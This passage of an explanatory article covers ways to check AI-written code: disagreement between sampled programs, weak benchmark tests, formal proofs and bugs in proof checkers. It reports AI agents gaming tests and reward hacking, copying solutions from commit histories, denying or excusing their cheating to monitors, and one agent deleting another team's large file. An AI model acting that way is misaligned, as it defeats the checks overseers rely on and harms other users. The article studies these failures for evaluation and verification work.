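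Testing a property requires no reference. A common property is that decoding reverses encoding. If a program saves a booking as text and reads it back, the booking should be unchanged. This test catches lost data, but not a mistake made in both directions. For example, if the program writes 3 April as 04/03 and reads it back in the same order, the test passes, but a customer's software may read the date as 4 March. Another property is that running `merge` on its own output should change nothing. The version with the nesting bug has this property on every list, so the test would never expose the bug.

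Crashes and memory errors are the easiest failures to detect, because the tester doesn't need to know what the program is for. But most wrong results don't cause a crash.

A language model can also judge a program or its output against a requirement in plain English, even where no other oracle exists, but the model's s is usually unknown. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents and software engineers looked for faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks from real projects. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common choice of main problem was tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The agents chose this problem for 4.1%. The engineers weren't infallible either, and they sometimes disagreed with one another.

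### Disagreement between programs

A team with no other oracle can ask the generator for a second program and compare the two. If they give different results on an input with only one right answer, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this observation into a measure. A generator's *incoherence* on a task is the chance that two programs drawn for it give different results on a sampled input. If Π₁ and Π₂ are independent draws from the generator and X is an input, then

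I = P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X)).

The incoherence I is at most twice the pointwise error E = P(Π(X) ≠ f(X)), where f is the correct function. If the two programs Π₁ and Π₂ disagree on X, at least one of them is wrong. The probability of that is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong. Each of these is E, because both programs come from the same generator, so I ≤ 2E.

Half the incoherence is therefore a lower limit on the error. In the invented `merge` example, 6% of programs have the nesting bug. Two programs disagree on a nested pair of intervals if exactly one has the bug, which happens with probability 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 11.3%. About a third of random pairs are nested, so incoherence is about 3.8% and the error must be at least 1.9%. The actual error is 2%. However, low incoherence puts no upper limit on the error. If 94% of programs had the bug, incoherence would be the same,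 but the error would be 31%.

If each input has only one correct output, a generator that never makes a mistake has zero incoherence, so a disagreement between sampled programs means at least one of them is wrong. This doesn't hold for a task such as returning any shortest route between two stations, where two correct programs can return different routes.

Valentin and colleagues use the earlier sampling formulas but count comparisons instead of tests. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate incoherence, and the zero-failure rule gives the number needed to set an upper limit on it. A limit of 1% at 95% confidence again requires 299 comparisons. Each comparison uses two new programs, so the tester would have to request 598 programs.

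To save money, the team drew only ten programs for each task and reused them across 1,000 generated inputs, comparing two chosen at random on each input. The formulas therefore apply to those ten programs, not to the generator. If none of the ten `merge` programs has the nesting bug, which happens about half the time, comparing them on 1,000 inputs will almost certainly reveal no disagreement.

### How much disagreement detected

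Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. The tasks came from HumanEval and from MBPP, a similar set of 426 short Python problems published by Google. Both benchmarks include a correct solution to each problem, so the team could measure the error separately. They made their inputs by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs instead of having a model write them, because a model's code might do better on inputs it wrote than on others.

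On average, incoherence revealed errors in 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model's programs made any error, and in 66% on HumanEval. These are percentages of tasks, although the abstract describes the result as identifying about two-thirds of incorrect programs. A disagreement between programs also doesn't show which one is wrong.

On tasks where the programs all agreed with one another, they still gave the wrong result on an average of 19% of inputs for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of the MBPP error may come from ambiguous task descriptions or faulty reference solutions, which the team lists as possible sources.

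Additional programs helped much more than additional inputs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and 50 exposed 81%. The cost rose from about $9 for ten programs per task to $44 for 50. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the detection rate only from 68% to 74%. Increasing the temperature from 0.2 to 1 raised the detection rate from 54% to 81%, probably because more varied programs are less likely to repeat the same mistake.

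The team also ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed no disagreement. The order was almost the same as for pass@1, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Researchers could use this ranking to compare models on tasks without known solutions, but it would favour a model that makes the same mistake every time. The models date from 2025 or earlier and wrote only short functions, so the detection rate may differ for current agents working on large programs.

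### When every program makes the same mistake

Programmers working separately can make the same mistake even if they share no code. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the 27-version experiment mentioned earlier. Students at two universities independently wrote programs from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. Some inputs were harder, and several programmers got them wrong.

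Programs that fail on the same input can still give different outputs. This is likely when the output is a long list, but impossible when it is yes or no, because there is only one wrong answer.

Samples from one model have more in common than the students' programs did, because they come from the same training and the same prompt. The original request for `merge` didn't specify how to handle touching intervals. If all the samples merged them and the customer wanted them separate, incoherence would be zero even though every program was wrong.

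### Choosing a program by agreement

Agreement can also help a team choose which program to use. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri, 2025) describes a method that generates many programs and has a model write test inputs without expected answers. It runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose results all match. If the largest group contains at least a chosen share τ of the programs, the method returns one of its members; otherwise, it returns no program.

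Luck in sampling is unlikely to make a small group look large. If a group's true share is C, the chance that it reaches a higher share τ among n programs is at most exp(−nD), where

D = τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C)).

For example, a group with a true share of 30% has at most about a 1 in 6,000 chance of making up half of 100 programs. But this bound doesn't protect against a wrong solution whose true share is more than half.

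Ravuri tested the method on 212 competition problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, using 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku for each problem. At one threshold, the method answered 37% of the problems with an error rate of 2%. At a stricter one, it answered 15.6% and made no errors. Ravuri chose the thresholds using the same problems, so these results probably overstate how well the method would do on new ones. Even if the thresholds had been chosen independently, no errors in 33 answers would only support an error rate below about 9% at 95% confidence. The 212 problems also exclude seven that allow more than one valid output, which the method can't handle.

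On HumanEval, four wrong programs came from groups large enough to pass the threshold, all because the model misread the task. One task was to sort integers by the sum of their digits, but the description didn't explain that a minus sign applies only to the first digit, so that −12 counts as −1 + 2 = 1. When Ravuri added a sentence to each of the four descriptions, the model's programs agreed on correct solutions. A team could clarify its own descriptions by asking the customer about any input for which a few programs give a different output from the rest.

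Other methods measure how evenly the programs are spread over the groups. If the groups have shares c₁, c₂ and so on, the chance that two randomly chosen programs belong to different groups is 1 − Σcᵢ², and the entropy is −Σcᵢ ln cᵢ. For the `merge` generator, with shares of 90%, 6% and 4%, the chance is 18% and the entropy is 0.39. Both measures, and the largest share, would stay the same if the correct programs made up the 4% group and programs with one of the bugs made up the 90% group.

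In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) form the groups by symbolic execution, which searches for an input on which two programs differ. If it finds none in ten seconds, they treat the programs as equivalent. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, the correlation between their entropy score and the share of tests passed was about −0.5 for GPT-3.5 and −0.3 for CodeGen, an older open model. Giving all five sampled programs equal weight worked about as well as using the model's token probabilities, so the method also suits models that don't reveal those probabilities.

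Their score adds up −log cᵢ without multiplying by each group's share, so one very rare program can make a model look highly uncertain. They also counted a program as correct if it passed 90% of the tests. When they used the score to decide which programs to withhold, they reported accepting wrong ones only 0.01% of the time, but a single mistake among the benchmark's 831 problems would be 0.12%. Judging by their other figures, they probably meant about 1%.

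### Weak tests in coding benchmarks

HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, averages only 7.7 test inputs per task. In 2023, the EvalPlus project increased the number of tests about 80-fold. It used a model to generate example inputs, altered them at random while keeping their types, and compared the results of each program being tested with those of a correct solution. The expanded tests rejected incorrect programs that the original tests had accepted.

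Newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench use real issues from open-source projects and the tests developers wrote when fixing those issues. The developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not to distinguish every correct fix from every wrong one. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes two earlier audits. In one, an average of 7.8% of the passing fixes from three systems were wrong. In the other, 12.75% of 251 fixes from a GPT-4 agent were wrong but passed the tests.

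In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had checked. They first added tests for code that each fix affected but the existing tests didn't run. They then had a model write wrong fixes that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 previously passing fixes from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

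In one issue, the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", so 25 fixes without the conversion passed, although they fail on a password stored as a number.

Some of the rejected fixes may have been valid. A model wrote the new tests, and the team relied on votes by three models to find tests that were too strict. Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests can both expose missed faults and reject valid alternatives.

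Existing tests are also often too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after estimating, from the audit described above, that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

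### What a pass is worth

How much a pass shows depends on how many of the candidates were right to begin with. Suppose correct programs always pass a set of tests and wrong ones pass 2% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are correct, those 100 pass along with 18 of the 900 wrong ones. A program that passes is then correct with a probability of 100/118, or 85%. If only ten of the 1,000 are correct, about 20 wrong ones pass with them, and the probability is only 34%. In general, if a share r of candidates is correct and wrong ones pass with probability w,

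P(correct | pass) = r/(r + w(1 − r)).

The same tests are therefore less reliable on harder tasks, where fewer candidates are correct. If the tests also reject half of the correct programs, the share of passing programs that are correct falls from 34% to 20%.

Generating more candidates doesn't ensure that the accepted one is correct. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Fan Long and Martin Rinard of SPR and Prophet, two older program-repair systems. Wrong fixes that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the systems searched a larger set of possible fixes and accepted an early one that passed, they sometimes found fewer correct repairs.

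If candidates also had to pass a second, independent set of tests that wrong programs pass 2% of the time, the 34% would rise to 96%. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because wrong programs that pass the first set tend to have subtle bugs that the second may miss too.

### Tests that the generator has seen

In this example, the 2% applies to the first program an agent writes without seeing the tests. If the agent keeps writing new wrong programs until one passes, it has about an even chance of succeeding within 35 attempts. An agent that can read the failure messages may need far fewer, because it can fix only what the tests check. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which novice programmers also wrote fixes that fitted the tests they were given but failed independent ones.

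The answers may also have been in a model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce official fixes or the exact text of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. While solving one task, GPT-5.2 recalled the `edit_only` option from Django's later release notes. The hidden tests required that option, but it wasn't in the task description. Passing such a test is evidence that the model memorized the answer, so it doesn't show how well the model would do on a company's private code.

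Agents sometimes find the answers to a test while they work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. An agent can also interfere with the test. An early system for repairing the programming language PHP accidentally made this possible, because the program it was repairing also helped to run the tests.

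*Reward hacking* means satisfying a task's checks without doing what the task was for. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

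Cheating rates vary widely between models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% with Grok 4.7 and 62.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These are averages over only 25 scenarios, and they cover more than tricking tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), for example, describes an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The averages may not predict how often an agent will game a team's own tests, but the choice of model clearly matters.

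Measured cheating rates can also be too low, because they depend on an oracle to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked had attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats its rates as lower limits because the monitoring model can miss cases, so the rates measure s × p. Asking the agents didn't solve the problem, since they often failed to admit the cheating or described it as allowed. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one, without relying on a judge. Detection is reliable for those shortcuts, but not for others that an agent might invent.

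### Keeping tests out of reach

A team can protect some of its tests by keeping them and their results from the agent until it has chosen a final program. These held-out tests lose their protection if the team reports each failure and lets the agent try again, because the agent soon starts writing programs to pass them too. Even without feedback, running 100 candidates on the same held-out tests and keeping one that passes brings back the base-rate problem.

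Random inputs are easier to protect, because the tester can draw new ones after the agent has finished. An agent can memorise the answers to 20 fixed tests of `merge`, but not to a million lists generated after it has finished. The tester should run the program on a machine where the program can't read the reference implementation or change the recorded results. The tester should also check that all the planned tests ran, because a skipped test can look like a pass. An agent that has seen the oracle's code may still exploit a gap in what the oracle checks, even on new inputs.

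## Proving the program instead of sampling it

Testing `merge` on a million random lists of two intervals would miss the all-day bug about 15% of the time. A proof can't miss it, because it follows the program's steps using variables instead of particular times, and so covers every list.

### A proof of `merge`, step by step

A *precondition* is a condition that a program's input is assumed to meet, and a *postcondition* is a condition that its output must then meet. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, give the example of a function that computes x − y. If the precondition is x > y, the postcondition can be that the result is positive. For `merge`, the precondition is that every input interval (s, e) satisfies 0 ≤ s < e ≤ 1,440. The postcondition combines the specification's two conditions, that the output covers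 the same minutes as the input and that its intervals are in order with gaps between them.

The program returns an empty list unchanged. For any other list, it sorts the intervals and keeps a current one, (a, b). The statement that stays true throughout its loop is called a *loop invariant*. In full, it has three parts:

1. The intervals already written out and (a, b) together cover exactly the minutes covered by the intervals handled so far.
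2. They are valid intervals in order of time, and each ends strictly before the next begins.
3. The current interval starts no later than any interval still to come.

The proof now splits into *proof obligations*, smaller statements that together imply the postcondition. The invariant must hold after the first interval, and it does because that interval is then the current one. Each further pass must preserve it. When no intervals remain, the program writes out the current one, and the first two parts of the invariant become the postcondition. The loop must also stop, which it does because each pass uses up one interval of a finite list.

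Most of the proof consists of showing that a pass preserves the invariant. Suppose the next interval is (s, e). If s ≤ b, the program replaces (a, b) with (a, max(b, e)). Part 3 guarantees that a ≤ s, so the two intervals leave no gap and together cover the minutes from a to max(b, e). If s > b, the program writes out (a, b) and makes (s, e) current. This leaves a gap between b and s, and part 3 still holds because the list is in order.

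Without part 3, this argument would fail even though the program is correct, because nothing would rule out s < a. Finding such extra facts is often the hardest part of a proof. Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet add proofs to existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The most common error was an invariant that the loop didn't preserve (175 cases), followed by unproved postconditions (91).

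An *SMT solver* can check obligations like these automatically. The verifier gives it the assumptions and the negation of the conclusion, and the solver looks for values that satisfy them all. If none exist, the obligation holds. For the version with the nesting bug, the solver would find values such as a = 540, b = 720, s = 600 and e = 660, which is 9:00–12:00 followed by 10:00–11:00. The version with the all-day bug discards an interval when e − s is a multiple of 1,440. Under the precondition, this happens only when s = 0 and e = 1,440, which the solver can find by algebra.

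A solver can also run out of time before it finds an answer. Timeouts were the most common error when Shefer and colleagues used Nagini, a solver-based verifier for Python.

Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, can check proofs without relying on a solver. A person or program writes the proof in full, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. This check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, so a second kernel can recheck a proof that the first has accepted.

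### Proving the model that wrote it

This proof is about one program, not the neural network that wrote it. The network can almost certainly write faulty programs, so nobody can avoid checking each program by proving that the network is always correct. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so every text up to the length limit has some chance of appearing, including every faulty version of `merge`. Software that discards unlikely tokens rules out some of these texts, but not necessarily the faulty programs. It is more realistic to claim that the generator error is low, and sampling can estimate that error.

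Researchers have proved properties of much smaller networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually to prove narrow properties, such as that slightly altering one picture doesn't change its label. Large language models have billions of parameters and run once for every token they write. The property "writes a correct program for every request" is also much harder to state as a formula than "gives this picture the same label".

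Proving something about the ordinary software around a model is easier than proving something about the model itself. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) treats the model's output as an input to that software that could be anything. Suppose an agent must never refund more than $100, and the surrounding software blocks larger refunds. A proof that the software always blocks them covers every call the model could propose, including one prompted by instructions hidden in a web page. Because the proof would hold for any model, it establishes nothing about the one in use.

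### Searching for proofs at random

A model can still help write a proof. It proposes one, and if the checker rejects it with an error message, the model tries again. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) points out that once the statement is right, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists, not what it contains.

If each attempt independently finds a valid proof with probability q, the search takes 1/q attempts on average. A weaker model needs more attempts, but a proof that passes is just as valid, because a sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, however many attempts the agent makes. By contrast, an agent that keeps submitting new wrong programs to a test suite will probably submit one that passes eventually.

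In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) try to predict how long the search takes. They divide it into four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and solving the proof obligations. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the stage repeats until it succeeds. A stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and the whole process takes 4/δ, or eight when δ is one half. They conclude that the process reaches a verified program with probability one whenever δ is above zero.

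The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the first stage produces the version of `merge` with the nesting bug, the code will compile, but no invariant can prove it correct. A later stage then has no chance of success, and the process cannot go back and rewrite the code. Real attempts also aren't independent, because a model may keep making the same mistake. And δ varies between tasks. If it is one half for some tasks and zero for the rest, those with δ of one half take eight attempts on average, while the rest never finish.

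Dantas and colleagues report over 90,000 simulated trials whose results closely match their formula. The simulations drew the length of each stage from the same probability model the formula assumes, with δ set between 0.1 and 0.9, so they confirm the algebra but aren't evidence about real models and verifiers. A team that has measured its own success rate at each stage could use 4/δ as a rough budget, but it would still need a limit on the number of attempts.

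### How often models succeed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models by giving them formal specifications and asking for a program and a proof that it met the specification. It used over 2,000 tasks in each of Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
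|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last column, so a team using one model should have expected lower figures. Results have improved a lot since then. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks included in the benchmark, GPT-5 solved 14.3%. In *P³* (2026), an agent with the specification and Lean's tools solved 68.8%, and one that planned the program and its proof together solved 74.6%. On *AutoSpec* (2026), a harder set of 159 Lean tasks published in November, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 73.0% overall but less than half of the more complex tier. These agents could run Lean repeatedly, for up to 100 turns in *AutoSpec*, so part of the improvement comes from better tools and more attempts.

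Proofs now take less work too. Engineers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, according to the blog ImperialViolet. The blog's author wrote a decompressor for the Zstandard file format in Lean and had models prove properties of the code that builds its decoding tables, such as that every decoding step leads to a valid table entry. Several models could do this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change the code to make the proofs easier, and the decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one.

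In all these benchmarks, the model receives a formal specification. Shefer and colleagues measured what happens without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced verified Dafny programs for 86% of 132 tasks when given a specification, but 29% when given only an English description and the function's name and types. In the second case, the model's own specification had to imply the one in the reference solution, so some of the failures may have been reasonable readings of the description.

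### SWE-Proof

Real requests are usually vague, and the new code has to work with a large existing program. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) formalizes all 500 Python issues in SWE-bench Verified.

For each issue, a model used the known correct fix to write a formal specification of what the code should do. It also translated the original buggy code and the fixed code into the verifier's language. The fixed version had to pass the verifier, while the buggy version and most slightly altered copies of the fix had to fail. For an issue in which the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram, the specification requires the smallest box that contains every point.

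A fix usually calls functions that it doesn't change, and proving them all correct would take too long. So the model summarised each one in an *axiom*, a statement that the proof takes for granted. For the histogram, one axiom states that an existing function, in a certain mode, returns all the points in order. Ma and colleagues did this in three proof systems: Nagini, Lean, and Velvet, which adds solver-based checking to Lean.

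They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 issues. The ranges below cover the three systems. For the last column, the agent also had to supply an implementation that passed the verifier, and at least two of three AI judges had to agree that it matched the patch.

| What the agent received | Passed hidden tests | Passed tests and verification |
|---|---|---|
| The issue | 85.0% | – |
| The issue and a verifier | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
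| The issue and the places to change | 88.2% | – |
| The issue, the places to change and a verifier | – | 89.6–92.0% |
| The issue, a correct specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

Passing the hidden tests was weak evidence that a patch was correct. For each passing patch in the first row, an AI auditor tried to write a test that the reference fix would pass and the agent's patch would fail. The auditor overturned 134 of 425 passing patches, or about 32%, which lowered the agent's success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. The drop is 26.8 percentage points of all tasks, although the paper describes it as 26.8% of passing patches.

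That figure counts differences from the reference fix, which aren't always mistakes. If an issue doesn't specify some behaviour, a patch that makes a different reasonable choice also counts as wrong. But the auditor may have missed faults in the remaining 291 patches.

A correct formal specification raised the success rate to about 95%. Some of this gain came from showing the agent which functions to change, but that alone gave only 88.2%. A structured specification in English scored higher on the tests, at 97.8%, but its success rate fell to 80.0% after an audit against the reference fix. Ma and colleagues conclude that a specification has to be formal to close the gap left by tests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they checked the patches written with a formal specification by proof against that specification. A proof covers every input but only the behaviour that the specification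 describes, while an audit could find a difference anywhere in the patch.

When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than without a verifier. The best of the three systems gained 0.6 points and the worst lost 1.2. The agent rarely had trouble with the proofs, so Ma and colleagues examined the specifications in a separate experiment. The model wrote a specification from the issue and the existing code, and three AI auditors checked it. On average, only 56% of the specifications passed, with rates from 46% in Nagini to 61% in Lean.

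The most common problem, in 42.5% of the specifications, was a lack of *faithfulness*, meaning that the specification left out part of what the issue required. Suppose a customer wants touching bookings joined both in the calendar and on invoices. An agent might write a perfect specification for the calendar and prove that its code meets that specification, but leave the invoices wrong. The second most common problem, in 13.1%, was that correct code would not satisfy the specification. Very few specifications let a wrong version of a function they covered pass the verifier.

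Agents that knew where to make changes succeeded on about 91% of issues when they also wrote and verified their own specifications, compared with 88.2% without a verifier. This fits the explanation above, because knowing where to make changes probably helped them cover the right functions.

The auditors also checked the specifications the agent wrote while fixing issues. They rejected 92% of the specifications for unsuccessful patches and 51% of those for successful ones. So a patch can pass every hidden test even when its specification is incomplete, in which case the proof covers only part of the change. The difference between the two rates doesn't show that bad specifications caused the failures, since a hard issue could lead to both a bad specification and a bad patch.

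The method also worked on 242 of 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the changes are about ten times as long. In 22 of the other 24, the fix changed nothing that a precondition or postcondition could describe, for example because it only renamed or moved code.

### Specifications that accept wrong programs

It is easy to write a specification that is too weak. Without the first condition for `merge`, a verifier would accept a program that always returns an empty list, and without the second, it would accept one that returns its input unchanged.

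In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier method in which a model writes a Dafny program and software converts it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those, acceptance mainly showed that the program would stop and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list. The model may have copied the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition either. The 5.3% of accepted programs that had any postcondition is a fairer figure than the 1.9% that Vempaty and colleagues emphasise, which counts only postconditions that used a definition from the separate specification. A postcondition written directly into the program can be just as strong.

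Their own system requires every component to refer to the specification, but 11.5% of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8% of 1,545 failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although errors in translation or in the tests could account for some of the failures. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original.

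One way to test a specification is to turn its postcondition into a program, then check that it accepts known correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Vempaty and colleagues applied this and related checks to 1,316 programs that had already passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, and only 535 (41%) passed these too. Comparing a model's specification with a reference specification is harder. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), the benchmark CLEVER requires a proof that the two are equivalent, while Verina first tries a model-based prover, which rarely settles the question, and then falls back on tests.

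A specification can also omit a requirement that seems too obvious to write down, such as finishing in a reasonable time. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When the researchers converted these programs to Python and ran them on the original tests, only six passed, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. The proofs guaranteed that each program would eventually finish with the right answer, but didn't limit how long it could take.

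Some requests contain contradictory requirements. In one of Shashank's examples, an online shop must offer free shipping from $50, and the total must never fall when a customer adds an item. A $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping, but a $50.00 basket costs $50.00, so no program can obey both rules. Three models each detected the conflict, resolved it in their own way and wrote at least 134 tests. Every program passed its own model's tests but broke one of the shop's rules.

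Shashank has two models separately write formal versions of a request, then uses a solver to look for a case that one version accepts and the other rejects. The customer can decide whether that case should be accepted without reading code. Like comparing two generated programs, this method can miss a violation when both versions interpret the request the same way. Across ten coding tasks with planted conflicts, the models' own tests missed all 33 violations. Shashank's method missed three, all on one task where both formal versions and all three models resolved an ambiguity the same way.

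The customer can also check the formal specification directly if it is easy to read. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a formal language close to English for instructions to set up computers. On 21 tasks, the verifier proved 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Checking the specification this way only works if the customer notices what it leaves out.

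### Assumptions about other code

The proof of `merge` assumes that the sorting function returns the same intervals in order of starting time. With the faulty version of TimSort, the proof would have been valid, but `merge` could still have crashed on certain enormous lists.

Differences between languages can cause a similar problem. Many proof languages use integers of unlimited size, while most programs store them in 64 bits. A proof about unlimited integers would therefore miss the absolute-value function's failure on the lowest 64-bit integer.

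SWE-Proof uses sampling to check these links. It tests each axiom by running the real function on random inputs and on cases chosen by a model. It also compares a runnable version of each verified implementation with the real repaired function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. If those inputs were independent and every result matched, the zero-failure rule would give 95% confidence that the two differ on fewer than three in 100,000 inputs generated the same way.

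For Lean and Velvet, a model has to translate the implementation into Python before this comparison can run. Ma and colleagues call that translation "the weakest link in the guarantee". A SWE-Proof certificate therefore combines a proof about every input with evidence from sampling that the proof applies to the code people will run.

### Errors in the checker

Proof checkers are programs too, and they have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. The second, which Ramana Kumar found, did affect comparator. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar wrote a proof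 that exploited both (Lean, 2026). A second checker helps, but a false proof can pass both checkers even if they have no bug in common.

Nobody is likely to trigger either bug by accident. They matter more when an agent makes thousands of attempts and its only goal is to get a proof accepted. The checker's rate of accepting false proofs is then tiny instead of zero, so the number of attempts matters again.

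A proof can also rely on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For an enormous starting position, its logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both results could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel worked correctly, but the proof used an extra axiom that allows compiled code to be trusted.

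Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, so a reviewer can reject any proof that uses an axiom they don't accept. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent with Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but only 96 under a stricter rule about axioms.

Verifiers such as Dafny depend on solvers, which are larger than Lean's kernel. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports an error in cvc5, a widely used solver. The company's engineers found the error while testing a verifier that relied on cvc5.

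### Bugs found in verified software

Random testing of verified programs gives some idea of how much these gaps matter. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published results from Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs and compares how different compilers handle them. Over three years, they used it to find more than 325 compiler bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, much of which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. Csmith found errors in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time, but none in its proved optimisation steps in about six years of processor time spent testing.

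AI-written software has now had a similar test. de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how an AI system converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes removing the proofs and documentation from this library, lean-zip, in April 2026 and having a Claude agent attack it without knowing that it was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers on 105.8 million inputs over about 19 hours.

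It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The other was in the software that runs every compiled Lean program, where a very large size could wrap around to a small one and let data overflow the space reserved for it.

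These fuzzers mainly detected crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed wrong output. The proof rules out data loss within its size limit, but the property it establishes would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged. Part of the evidence that lean-zip handles the real zlib format is that the converted program passed the library's test suite.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that their developers had proved correct. Fonseca's team found 16 bugs through testing and code review, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. None was in the proved protocols that coordinate the computers. Most were where the verified code met unverified code, such as the operating system or the network, and involved a false assumption about how the other side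 behaved. The team then built a tool to test these assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

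## Accepting a large generated program and checking it in use

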